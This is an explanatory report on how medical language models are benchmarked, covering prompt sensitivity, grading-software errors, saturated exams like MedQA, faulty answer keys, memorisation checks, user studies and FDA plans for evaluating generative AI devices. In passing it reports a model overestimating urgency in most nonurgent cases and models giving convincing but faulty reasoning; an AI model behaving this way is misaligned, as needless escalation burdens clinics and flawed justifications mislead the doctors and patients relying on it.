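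### How much of the loss came from the software?

The chain-of-thought result looks doubtful because the test cut off every reply at 256 tokens and the grading program took the first valid letter it found as the answer. One question in the paper describes a baby with a white, curd-like patch in the mouth. MedGemma's reply starts with "A) Tuberculosis", described as rare in children, then moves on to B and breaks off before reaching a conclusion, so the program records the answer as A. The correct answer was D, candidiasis, which the model had given when asked directly.

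Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that grading problems can't explain the loss, because the program failed to find an answer in only 2.1% of the chain-of-thought replies. But that figure doesn't include replies where the program found a letter that wasn't the model's conclusion. For comparison, Warner and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens per reply.

Google's own results also count against the idea that step-by-step reasoning hurts MedGemma. Its *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4B model a score of 55.7% on the same 4,183 questions, also at a temperature of zero. Google's prompt told the model to reason step by step and then write "Final Answer:" followed by the letter. The score is 14 points higher than the March 2026 study's chain-of-thought score and 8 points higher than its direct score. MedGemma can therefore reason step by step and still score higher than it did with any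 prompt in the study. The result doesn't prove that reasoning helped, because Google knew which format suited its model and didn't publish a direct score for comparison.

The gap is larger on PubMedQA. With the full abstract in the prompt, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured 45.8% for the 4B model and 38.2% for the 27B model. Both scores are below the roughly 55% that always answering "yes" would get. Google reports 73.4% and 76.8%, the second with extra computing at test time. Google used 500 questions and the later study used 1,000, but that difference can hardly explain gaps of 28 and 39 points.

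The fall in accuracy to 20.2% after a simple reordering of the options is hard to reconcile with a separate test, in which Sadanandan and Behzadan asked 1,000 questions in four option orders and translated each answer letter back into the option it stood for. Average accuracy in that test was 45.1% and varied little between the orders.

The most likely explanation is that the reordered answers in the main test were scored against the old answer key. Suppose MedGemma kept choosing the same option wherever it appeared. After every option moved by one letter, all its correct answers would count as wrong under the old key, and about a third of its wrong answers would count as right because they would now have the old correct letter. The resulting score would be about 17.5%, close to the reported 20.2%.

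Another part of the test fits this explanation even better. When the researchers swapped only the wrong options, accuracy stayed at 47.6%, but the flip rate was 36.1%. If the swap exchanged two of the three wrong options and the model kept choosing the same content, the letter of its answer would change on about 35% of the questions. So the program may have counted changes of letter as changes of answer.

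MedGemma's answers were far from stable when the options were reordered. After every option moved by one letter, it gave the same letter as before on 27% of the questions, which means it switched to a different option. The true flip rate for that reordering is therefore at least 27%, but we can't tell from the paper's figures how much higher it is.

The paper's question-by-question counts also don't match its reported scores. The counts imply 54.1% for the direct prompt and 48.4% for chain of thought, both about 6.5 points higher than reported. The cause of the mismatch is unclear, but the difference between the prompts is 5.7 points either way.

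The study also shortened the PubMedQA abstracts, and its advice on how to do this may be backwards. It recommends cutting text from the end, saying the model needs the beginning. But according to the paper's own definitions, the model scored 44.5% with the second half of the abstract and only 13.8% with the first half. It scored 41.9% with sentences from the conclusion alone, compared with 28.9% for the introduction. That makes more sense, because the findings usually come near the end.

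### Rewording the same case

Changing the wording is harder to test than changing the order, because new wording may also change the medical meaning. Software that compares texts by their embeddings rates "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as similar, but they require different answers.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reword 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA in ten ways each. For example, it expanded abbreviations or replaced clinical terms with everyday ones. It had to leave the answer options unchanged and preserve every clinical fact.

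The team then checked the 2,000 rewordings with three models trained to classify whether one text implies another. A rewording passed if at least two of the models classified it and the original as implying each other. Two language models and a clinician reviewed the 1,776 that passed, and the clinician, who had the final say, rejected 15. The remaining 1,761 rewordings probably keep the medical meaning, although a second clinician would have made the check stronger.

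The team tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some general and some medically tuned. They kept the option order fixed and read the answers from token probabilities, which removed randomness and most formatting problems, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

Between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and question set. Models answered between 15% and 37% of the questions correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. The second range is higher because each question had almost nine rewordings on average, and one change was enough for a question to count. Rephrasing what the question asked was among the most disruptive changes. Putting clinical language into everyday words also changed many answers, especially on MedQA. Abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice usually had less effect.

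Stability alone is weak evidence of quality, because a model that is wrong in every wording counts as perfectly stable. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest worst-case instability, at 15%, but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was the most accurate, at 72%, and also the most unstable, at 37%.

Medical tuning did not consistently change how sensitive scores were to the prompt. In 14 comparisons between a medical model and a similar general one, only one difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and in that case the medical model was less stable. One such result in 14 could easily be chance.

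Some of the instability arose because the team had stored the models' weights at reduced precision to save memory. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B at full precision, its worst-case instability on DiagnosisQA fell from 20% to 12%. Full precision helped less for most of the other models they retested, and in a few cases it increased instability.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) provides much weaker evidence. Alkaeed tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 MedMCQA samples. Software replaced medical terms with supposed synonyms and used embeddings to check them. Some replacements kept the meaning, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", but in another of the paper's examples, "auscultation" (listening to the body) became "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it). Alkaeed acknowledges that embeddings can miss important clinical differences.

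The paper's conclusion reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed. These figures closely match the paper's response rates, which count valid replies rather than correct ones. They can't be ordinary accuracy scores, since even GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt reached only 79.1% on MedMCQA. The study therefore suggests that changing the prompts produced slightly more unusable replies, but it doesn't show how often the medical answers changed.

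### Are newer models more stable?

Older models could be extremely sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompts than with its best.

Meta's Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Brittlebench*, using six general multiple-choice benchmarks. They added typing errors, stray punctuation, irrelevant context and paraphrases, none of which should change the right answer. The models had to answer with a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy from each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

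| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Claude was the most stable model overall, but typing errors lowered its scores almost as much as they lowered the scores of much weaker models. Paraphrases did little harm to most models, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote them in clear, standard language, while real patients and doctors may write less tidily. The figures are somewhat higher than the drop a typical change would cause, because each is the largest of several drops and Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once.

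Thinking step by step raised Claude's accuracy, but three kinds of word-level error still lowered it by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 points without step-by-step thinking.

On medical questions, the best evidence about option order comes from Warner and colleagues. They ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks once in the original order and twice with shuffled options, and found that smaller models usually suffered more. On M-ARC, a small set of medical reasoning questions, they also repeated the test with the order unchanged, to see how much the scores varied by chance. The figures are the gaps between the highest and lowest scores:

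| Model | Gap with shuffled options | Gap with the order unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

The order clearly mattered for Grok 4. For the other two models, the extra variation was only two or three points, which could be chance on a small benchmark.

Two other papers on medical questions report very different effects from shuffling the answer options. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) found that shuffling changed average accuracy by less than one point for every model tested. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini fell from 76.5% to 32.0% on 200 MedQA questions after a single shuffle. It also reports that the model chose the same option in both orders only 28.5% of the time, barely more than random guessing would produce. Such inconsistency would be very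 unusual for a model of its ability. As with MedGemma, an error in matching letters to options seems more likely.

Small recent models still change some of their answers when a long list of options is reordered. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which used questions with 20 options, shuffling the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the options the model had practically ruled out, and leaving the plausible ones in place, still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of the answers, so a preference for certain letters can't fully explain the changes.

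The leading models seem much less sensitive than those of 2023, at least to option order and clean paraphrases. Some of this improvement is a side effect of higher scores, because a model that scores 96% under each of two prompts can change its answer on at most 8% of the questions. Typing errors remain a weakness. The newest commercial models in these tests date from late 2025, so their successors may do better.

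### Voting, probabilities and better reporting

Voting over several option orders, as Medprompt does, can cancel out some of the effect of position. In the MedGemma study, a vote over four orders scored 49.0%, while single orders averaged 45.1%. A program can also treat disagreement as a warning, and withhold the answer or pass the question to a person if the model chooses a different option each time.

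Voting across several runs multiplies the computation and can't correct errors that the runs share. Shuffling the answer options doesn't address changes in wording, and it only works for questions that list options, which patients' questions rarely do. If a developer uses voting to get a benchmark score, the score applies to the product only if the product uses voting too.

*Consider, Then Choose* proposes a different remedy, called Runoff, which first identifies the few options the model rates as plausible and then compares only those. This removes the influence of the other options, but Runoff still needs an initial list of options.

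Reading a model's answer from its token probabilities avoids having to find the answer in a long reply. But answers can still change with the prompt's wording, as they did when Alkaeed and colleagues used this method. The method also leaves the model no room to reason before answering, so it is a poor test of reasoning models. Developers of commercial models often don't give outsiders the probabilities it requires.

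Testers can also measure and report the instability by choosing a set of prompts in advance, running all of them, and publishing the average, the spread and the worst result. If five prompts scored 78%, 82%, 84%, 85% and 86%, the report would give an average of 83%, a range of eight points and a worst score of 78%. Choosing the prompts in advance stops a developer from leaving out the one that scored 78%. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) does something similar for small models, showing the range over one fixed prompt and three rewordings next to the score each task requires.

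The result depends on which prompts are in the set. Almost any model would look stable across a few polite paraphrases, so a set for a patient-facing product should include typing errors and everyday language. The number of prompts also matters, because the lowest-scoring of ten equally good prompts will tend to look worse than it is, by the same logic as the winner's curse.

The MedGemma results also suggest testing the grading software before blaming the model. A person can compare a sample of replies with the letters the program recorded, especially where a reply was cut off. For shuffled options, the tester can feed in a perfect set of answers, shuffle the options and mark them again, and the score should still be 100%.

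## What does a high benchmark score fail to show?

Better prompts and careful grading make a benchmark score more accurate, but a high score can still come from a faulty answer key, memorized questions or an exam format that makes answering easier. These problems matter more as models approach full marks, because few real differences in ability are left to measure.

### A perfect score on MedQA

In September 2026, OpenEvidence's new model Darwin became the first to score 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The test had 660 questions (TechTarget, *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*). Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% (two wrong answers), Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% (five) and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% (six).

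These scores are a clear case of saturation, where the leading models are too close to the top of a benchmark to be told apart. Darwin leads Claude by two questions. If the two models were equally good and their results differed on only two questions, one or the other would get both right half the time. Darwin's perfect score on 660 questions also doesn't show that its true error rate is zero. A model that gets 0.4% of such questions wrong would have about a 7% chance of the same score.

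On the full MedQA test set of 1,273 questions, the best scores have stayed around 95% since o1-preview's 96.0% in 2024. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the top score, 94.7%, in tests from September 2026. Two DeepSeek models were so close behind that the data can't reliably rank the four.

A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between models when their scores are still far below 100%. On PubMedQA, the 14 models in the same study all scored between 74.8% and 81.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 200 times as many weights, by 77.8% to 76.0%. The best score was less than half a percentage point above GPT-4's 2023 score. Nananukul and Kejriwal consider only MedQA saturated, but PubMedQA seems no better for ranking current models.

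### What if the answer key is wrong?

Google researchers had at least three US physicians answer every question in the MedQA test set and judge the official answer. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a lab result. Another 2.9% probably had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. These figures include only questions on which all three physicians on a panel agreed. With a majority vote, the team would have discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

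If 2.9% of the 1,273 official answers are wrong (about 37), a model that always gave the physicians' answer would score about 97%, and probably a little less because some questions have missing information. That may be why scores on the full set have stalled. A model that scored 100% on the full set would have given about 37 answers that a panel of physicians rejects.

TechTarget doesn't explain how Darwin's 660 questions were chosen, which matters because a random selection would have contained about 19 wrong official answers. Since all four models scored above 99%, the selection may have left out many of the doubtful questions. If so, Darwin's result is better evidence of medical knowledge but isn't comparable with scores on the full set. If the doubtful questions were included, the models must have agreed with the answer key even where it was wrong, perhaps because they had seen it in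 training.

Another check found more disagreement with the key, though on a selection of difficult questions. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians assessed GPT-4's answers to 319 MedQA questions without seeing the key. On 97 of them (30%), neither clinician arrived at the official answer. That rate can't be applied to MedQA as a whole, because the team deliberately chose questions that GPT-4 got wrong according to the key, and a faulty key makes a correct answer look wrong. The clinicians had also read GPT-4's explanations, which may have swayed them.

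In 2025, OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. It used the public sample exam that Kung and colleagues had used for ChatGPT, without the image questions. OpenEvidence disagreed with the answer key on one Step 3 question, and seven psychiatrists and the official label of the antidepressant Wellbutrin supported its answer. The company was probably right, but a developer who checks the key only where its model lost a point can only raise the score. A fair audit would also check questions the model got right, in case the key and the model are both wrong.

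OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, criticised the use of MedQA for an "obvious data contamination issue" when the NYU Langone team used it and HealthBench to compare OpenEvidence with general models, Spichak reports. The MedQA questions have been freely available for years, so the same concern applies to Darwin's perfect score. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* relays the company's description of MedQA as "fully-independent". The questions may have been written independently, but Darwin could still have been trained on them.

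Darwin's score doesn't describe the model that OpenEvidence gives doctors by default. Most doctors can't use Darwin, which is a research preview for selected institutions. The default model, Osler, answers in under five seconds. OpenEvidence also cautions that the benchmarks test models without a doctor involved, and that a good answer is one that helps a doctor make a better decision.

### Does the model need the answer options?

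A doctor has to think of possible diagnoses, while a multiple-choice question lists four, one of which is always correct. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested how much the options help by giving twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, first with the options and then without. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each free-text answer matched the key. A human expert checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 49.

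Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Three of the models show the range (their scores are calculated from other figures in the paper):

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 66% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86% | 49% |
| MedGemma 4B | 79% | 39% |

Blind guessing explains only part of the drop. If the models knew the answer to 50.9% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score about 63%. The other 19 points must come from ruling out wrong options, recognising the right one, or the test without options being unfairly hard in some way.

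The test without options was partly unfair, because some exam questions ask which of several statements is false, and nobody can answer those without seeing the statements. The team used every question from the three sets, so the 50.9% probably understates what the models know. A fairer test would first remove the questions that a doctor couldn't answer without the options.

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically tuned models rely more on the answer options, because the two MedGemma models had the largest drops. The finding is tentative because it rests on only two such models, and it doesn't hold on every benchmark. On MedBullets, MedGemma 4B lost 28 points, about the average, while two general models lost 35.

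Bedi and colleagues (2025) ran another test in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replacing the familiar correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They started with 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. A model that knows why the other three options are wrong should still get these questions right.

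All six models did worse. Llama 3.3 70B lost 38 percentage points, GPT-4o 37, Gemini 2.0 Flash 34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26. The two reasoning models lost less. o3-mini dropped 16 points and DeepSeek-R1 dropped 9, or six of the 68 questions. Some of the loss may reflect a reluctance to choose an option that is rarely correct in exams, rather than weak medical reasoning. The models are now old. Since the reasoning models lost the least, current models would probably lose less than GPT-4o did, but a score on the original questions can't confirm that.

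Image questions raise a similar problem, since GPT-4 could answer most of them without seeing the images. Later models can also guess correctly when important information is missing, and they sometimes justify their answers with convincing but faulty reasoning. A patient's age, symptoms and history often point to the answer, so a model can legitimately infer it from the text, but a high score on such questions is weak evidence that the model can read a scan. Running the test without images would show how much of the score depends on them.

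### Could the model have memorised the questions?

To look for signs of memorisation, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question. A model that can reproduce a specific case from four diagnoses may well have had the question in its training data. Qwen 3.7 Plus reproduced 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and the weakest model 9.3%.

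The models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others when the options were shown, and 14.5 points higher when they weren't. The models may have memorized those questions, but easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. For example, a model could infer much of a question from a list of four drugs for the same disease.

For every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity with the questions doesn't account for most of the score. This is only partly reassuring, because reconstructing a question requires much more memory than answering it on the exam. Someone who has seen a question before may remember the answer on reading it again but be unable to write out the question from its options. They acknowledge that a failed reconstruction doesn't prove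 the question was new to the model.

### What happens when patients use the model?

Even a model that has the right knowledge for the right reasons must communicate it to the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) describes a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical situation, then decided which conditions might explain it and what kind of care to seek. The researchers assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

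When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used other sources.

Information was lost both when users described the case and when they interpreted the models' replies. Many users left out important details, as patients often do, whereas the models tested alone had received the complete description. In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds of the time, and users then missed roughly half of those conditions. The models often suggested several conditions, and people without medical training had trouble telling which one mattered.

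Identifying the condition didn't guarantee good advice. The models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, but the simulations didn't predict the failures they saw with real people.

All three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask more follow-up questions and recover some of the missing details, and it might give one clear recommendation instead of a list. Exam scores can't show whether newer models have improved in these ways, because an exam question already contains the relevant details and no user has to interpret the answer.

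A test can also be unfair to a model by restricting the conversation. In early 2026, a study found that ChatGPT Health, a newer product from OpenAI for consumers, underestimated the urgency of about 52% of emergencies. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that a member of OpenAI's health team objected that the researchers had made it choose from a list after a single message and hadn't let it ask questions. The objection is fair, since asking questions is a large part of judging urgency. It also supports testing the product with real users, as Bean and colleagues did with the older models.

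In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence a similar task, and it chose the right level of urgency in 71.3% of cases. It underestimated the urgency of 12.5% of emergencies but overestimated that of 68.0% of nonurgent cases. A single accuracy figure would not show this imbalance. Caution is much safer for a patient with a heart attack, but sending two-thirds of minor cases to more urgent care could overwhelm a clinic.

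### What do broader tests add?

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) describes how OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria for marking the answers. An answer can therefore gain marks for a correct diagnosis and lose marks for omitting a danger sign.

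When HealthBench came out in 2025, the best model scored 60% overall and 32% on the 1,000 hardest conversations. These figures, which Ismail and colleagues cite as evidence that the benchmark is far from saturated, are out of date. In the NYU Langone comparison, a GPT model scored 88.0% on HealthBench, and Darwin has since scored 82.7% on HealthBench Professional, a version built around doctors' use of AI. Differences in the questions and grading make these scores hard to compare directly, but there is clearly much less room for improvement than in 2025.

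*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts 121 tasks from the work of doctors and hospitals into five categories, which clinicians checked: supporting clinical decisions, writing clinical notes, communicating with patients, helping with research and handling administration. A licensing exam doesn't test note writing, so a hospital that wants a system to write discharge letters can look at the scores for that category instead.

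Grading is less certain on broader tests. MedHELM uses several language models as a jury to grade open-ended answers. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with one another, at 0.43. So the jury is about as good a grader as another clinician, but clinicians often disagree about what makes a good answer.

The test by Ismail and colleagues is much harder. Practising clinicians wrote five complicated cases and a total of 184 criteria, each weighted from 1 for trivial to 5 for critical. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered once, without tools or a search for better prompts. They met only 32% to 42% of the 108 critical criteria, and all three missed the same 55.

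In one case, a patient admitted with heart failure then developed digoxin poisoning. A blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which suggested excess fluid was no longer the main problem. All three models missed this and kept the original diagnosis of heart failure. An exam question usually presents the decisive clue more plainly and has only one diagnosis to find.

The paper's main conclusion, that models meet trivial criteria and fail critical ones, is weaker than it sounds. The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria, but there were only ten. They met 27% to 45% of the 44 medium-weight criteria, about the same as for the critical ones. One obstetric case accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Without that case, the count would be 22 out of 70. The team kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%, so these pass rates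 don't apply to ordinary cases.

These tests still mostly judge the final answer. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that systems which carry out several steps of clinical work need tests of their reasoning, the safety of the process and their use of resources. For example, two systems may reach the same diagnosis, one after ordering a blood test and the other after ordering a risky biopsy. The MAI-DxO exercise took an early step in this direction by adding up the cost of every test.

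### Why keep using exams?

Multiple-choice exams are cheap to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $60.60 to put 3,076 questions to twelve models, which is less than a fifth of a cent per answer. A hospital could repeat such a test whenever a supplier updates its model. Asking clinicians to grade the same number of free-text answers would cost far more, and a randomised study takes so long that the models it tested may be obsolete by the time it is published.

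Exam scores are easy to compare because a program can mark every model by the same rule. For instance, Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run itself, scored 91.9% on MedQA in 2026, above GPT-4's 86.1% in 2023. Scores on open-ended tasks are harder to compare over time because they can shift when the grader changes.

The best argument for exams is that they can expose missing knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B got about a third of the MedQA questions wrong, even though the options included the correct answer. Unless formatting problems caused those errors, a hospital has good reason not to rely on that model's medical knowledge. Thousands of short questions also cover far more of medicine than five detailed cases can. A developer can look for weak subjects on MedMCQA, where the best model's score of 83.8% is still below the 90% that strong human candidates achieve.

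A high overall score on a medical benchmark doesn't show how well a model reasons unless the results are broken down by type of question. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA all mix questions that need several steps of reasoning with others that require only a remembered fact. A model could therefore gain several points by learning more facts without reasoning any better.

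Some of the exams' weaknesses are also cheap to fix. Running the questions without answer options cost Nananukul and Kejriwal another $18.85, excluding grading. It widened the average gap between large and small models from 10.1 to 13.4 points. They also used the models to look for errors in the answer key, flagging questions that every model missed and on which at least eight of the twelve chose the same "wrong" answer. Models can share a misconception, so a physician has to make the final decision, but would need to review only a short list of questions.

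## How do regulators use benchmark scores?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has set a benchmark score that a medical language model must reach before doctors or patients can use it. Regulators in both places ask developers for evidence that a product works, but developers mostly choose their own tests and must then argue that the results are good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering using benchmarks more systematically. The EU can treat benchmark results as one reason to impose extra duties on a general-purpose model.

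| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Role of test results | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | in force | evidence that a device is safe and effective for its intended use | none for generative AI |
| FDA discussion paper | request for comments | benchmarks first, then tests in clinical conditions | none |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | in force | evidence of performance for the intended purpose | none |
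| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | adopted, but not yet applicable to medical devices | developers declare their product's accuracy | none |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | in force | one of several grounds for extra duties | none for benchmarks, but a threshold for training compute |

### Devices, not models

The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). GenAI, or generative AI, includes language models. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. So GPT-5's high score on MedQA didn't make it a device, and a much weaker model would be part of one if a company sold it to detect strokes.

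Some medical software falls outside device law, including certain tools that support a health professional's decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that one condition for these tools is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A chatbot that tells patients what to do has no professional reviewing its recommendations.

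The FDA does set numerical pass marks for some other devices. For one type of continuous glucose monitor, the company has to show, with 95% confidence, that more than 70% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL fall within 15% of a blood measurement. But a question about chest pain may have several acceptable answers, so a model's response can't always be checked against one true value, as a glucose reading can.

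It is unclear whether any generative AI device is in use under FDA rules. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, points to an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025, which it describes as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, supervised by clinicians. But the trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be right if UpDoc's product isn't on sale yet, or if MedTech Dive doesn't count a language model wrapped around fixed rules.

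### How the FDA might judge risk

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that it changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence companies must submit. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

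Developers of ordinary medical software can test a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. A language model's range of inputs and outputs may be too large for that, according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA therefore looked to how doctors are assessed, since no examiner tests a doctor on every case that might come up.

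How much testing a product needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics reproduces some of the agency's examples, which fit into a simple grid:

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives advice** | recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy | advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| **Acts without a clinician** | prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

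The FDA looks at what the output does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make a firm instruction less directive. A conversation can start with general information and end with instructions. The risk may be higher when the user is a patient or a generalist, who is less able than a specialist to spot a mistake.

Under the FDA's approach, sending people to more urgent care than they need would also count as an error, so OpenEvidence's excessive caution with nonurgent cases would count against it.

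The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid doesn't specify which products are devices, how much evidence each region requires, or how the regions correspond to the three existing risk classes for devices.

### Ten elements to benchmark

The FDA's proposed evaluation starts with benchmarking, meaning reusable tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a developer would test those that suit the product's intended use and risk:

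| Element | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | too little or too much escalation, and false reassurance |
| Staying within its scope | resistance to manipulation, without refusing reasonable requests |
| Expressing uncertainty | false confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
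| Gathering and analysing information | follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | doses by weight or kidney function, and implausible values |
| Communication | suitable language, and encouragement to trust the device too much |
| Robustness | repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
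| Acting over several steps (agentic devices only) | tool errors, and human checks before irreversible actions |

MedQA mainly tests clinical knowledge and some analysis of information already provided in the question, so a perfect score would leave most of the list untested. MedCalc-Bench would help test calculation, and shuffling the answer options, as Warner and colleagues did, would help test part of robustness.

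The robustness element is particularly useful because it would reveal the instability described earlier. But the FDA hasn't proposed a maximum flip rate, so two companies could report the same rate and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks may suffer from contamination, saturation and a lack of representative cases. It asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep secret test sets and run parts of the evaluation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Secret questions are much harder to memorise, but the public can't check their answer key. Given the errors in MedQA's key, whoever keeps a secret test should have its answers audited.

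### Who sets the pass mark?

Developers would have to set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing. This would prevent a company that hoped for 90% from setting the passing score at 80% after it scored 84%, though the company could still choose 80% before testing.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that acceptance criteria are supposed to follow from a device's design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how a developer should write those requirements for a system with varied outputs. Lenz, an expert on device regulation, thinks that question should be settled before choosing a test. The criticism is fair, because a rule that requires a threshold without a method for choosing one mostly leaves the company and its FDA reviewer to argue about the threshold when they meet.

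As another safeguard, the agency wants the experts who judge the answers to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. The same would apply to a language model used as a grader, so a company that built its product on GPT-5.5 couldn't use another OpenAI model to grade it.

Innolitics welcomes automated grading because it could reduce the cost of expert review. The firm has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of testing, but expert review is expensive. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025), whose first author works at the FDA, sorts evaluations into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by models, and describes a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale.

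### Testing the product people will use

The FDA wants a score for the deployed configuration. It would test the final product as configured for real use, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general model that other companies build products on.

A company could raise its product's score with Medprompt, retrieved documents or a vote over five runs, but the gain would count only if the product did the same for every patient. The company couldn't rely on the MedQA score that OpenAI or Google announced for the underlying model, because the product's own instructions and safeguards may change the answers.

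Information about the underlying model could still help. The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer would describe details such as the training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for announcing updates. Companies that build on the model could refer to the file with permission, but would still have to test their own devices. Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

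### From the benchmark to the clinic

After benchmarking comes what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. It lists five approaches, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. The developer runs the device on real patient data from the past.
2. The device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs are kept out of patients' care.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
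4. Clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. The developer runs a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and sometimes assigns them to groups at random.

The required approach would depend on the product, and many devices might never need a prospective study. But for a patient-facing chatbot, the first two approaches could miss the communication failures that Bean and colleagues found with real users. A test on old records doesn't involve users. Actors would be better, as long as their scripts allowed them to be as vague as real patients.

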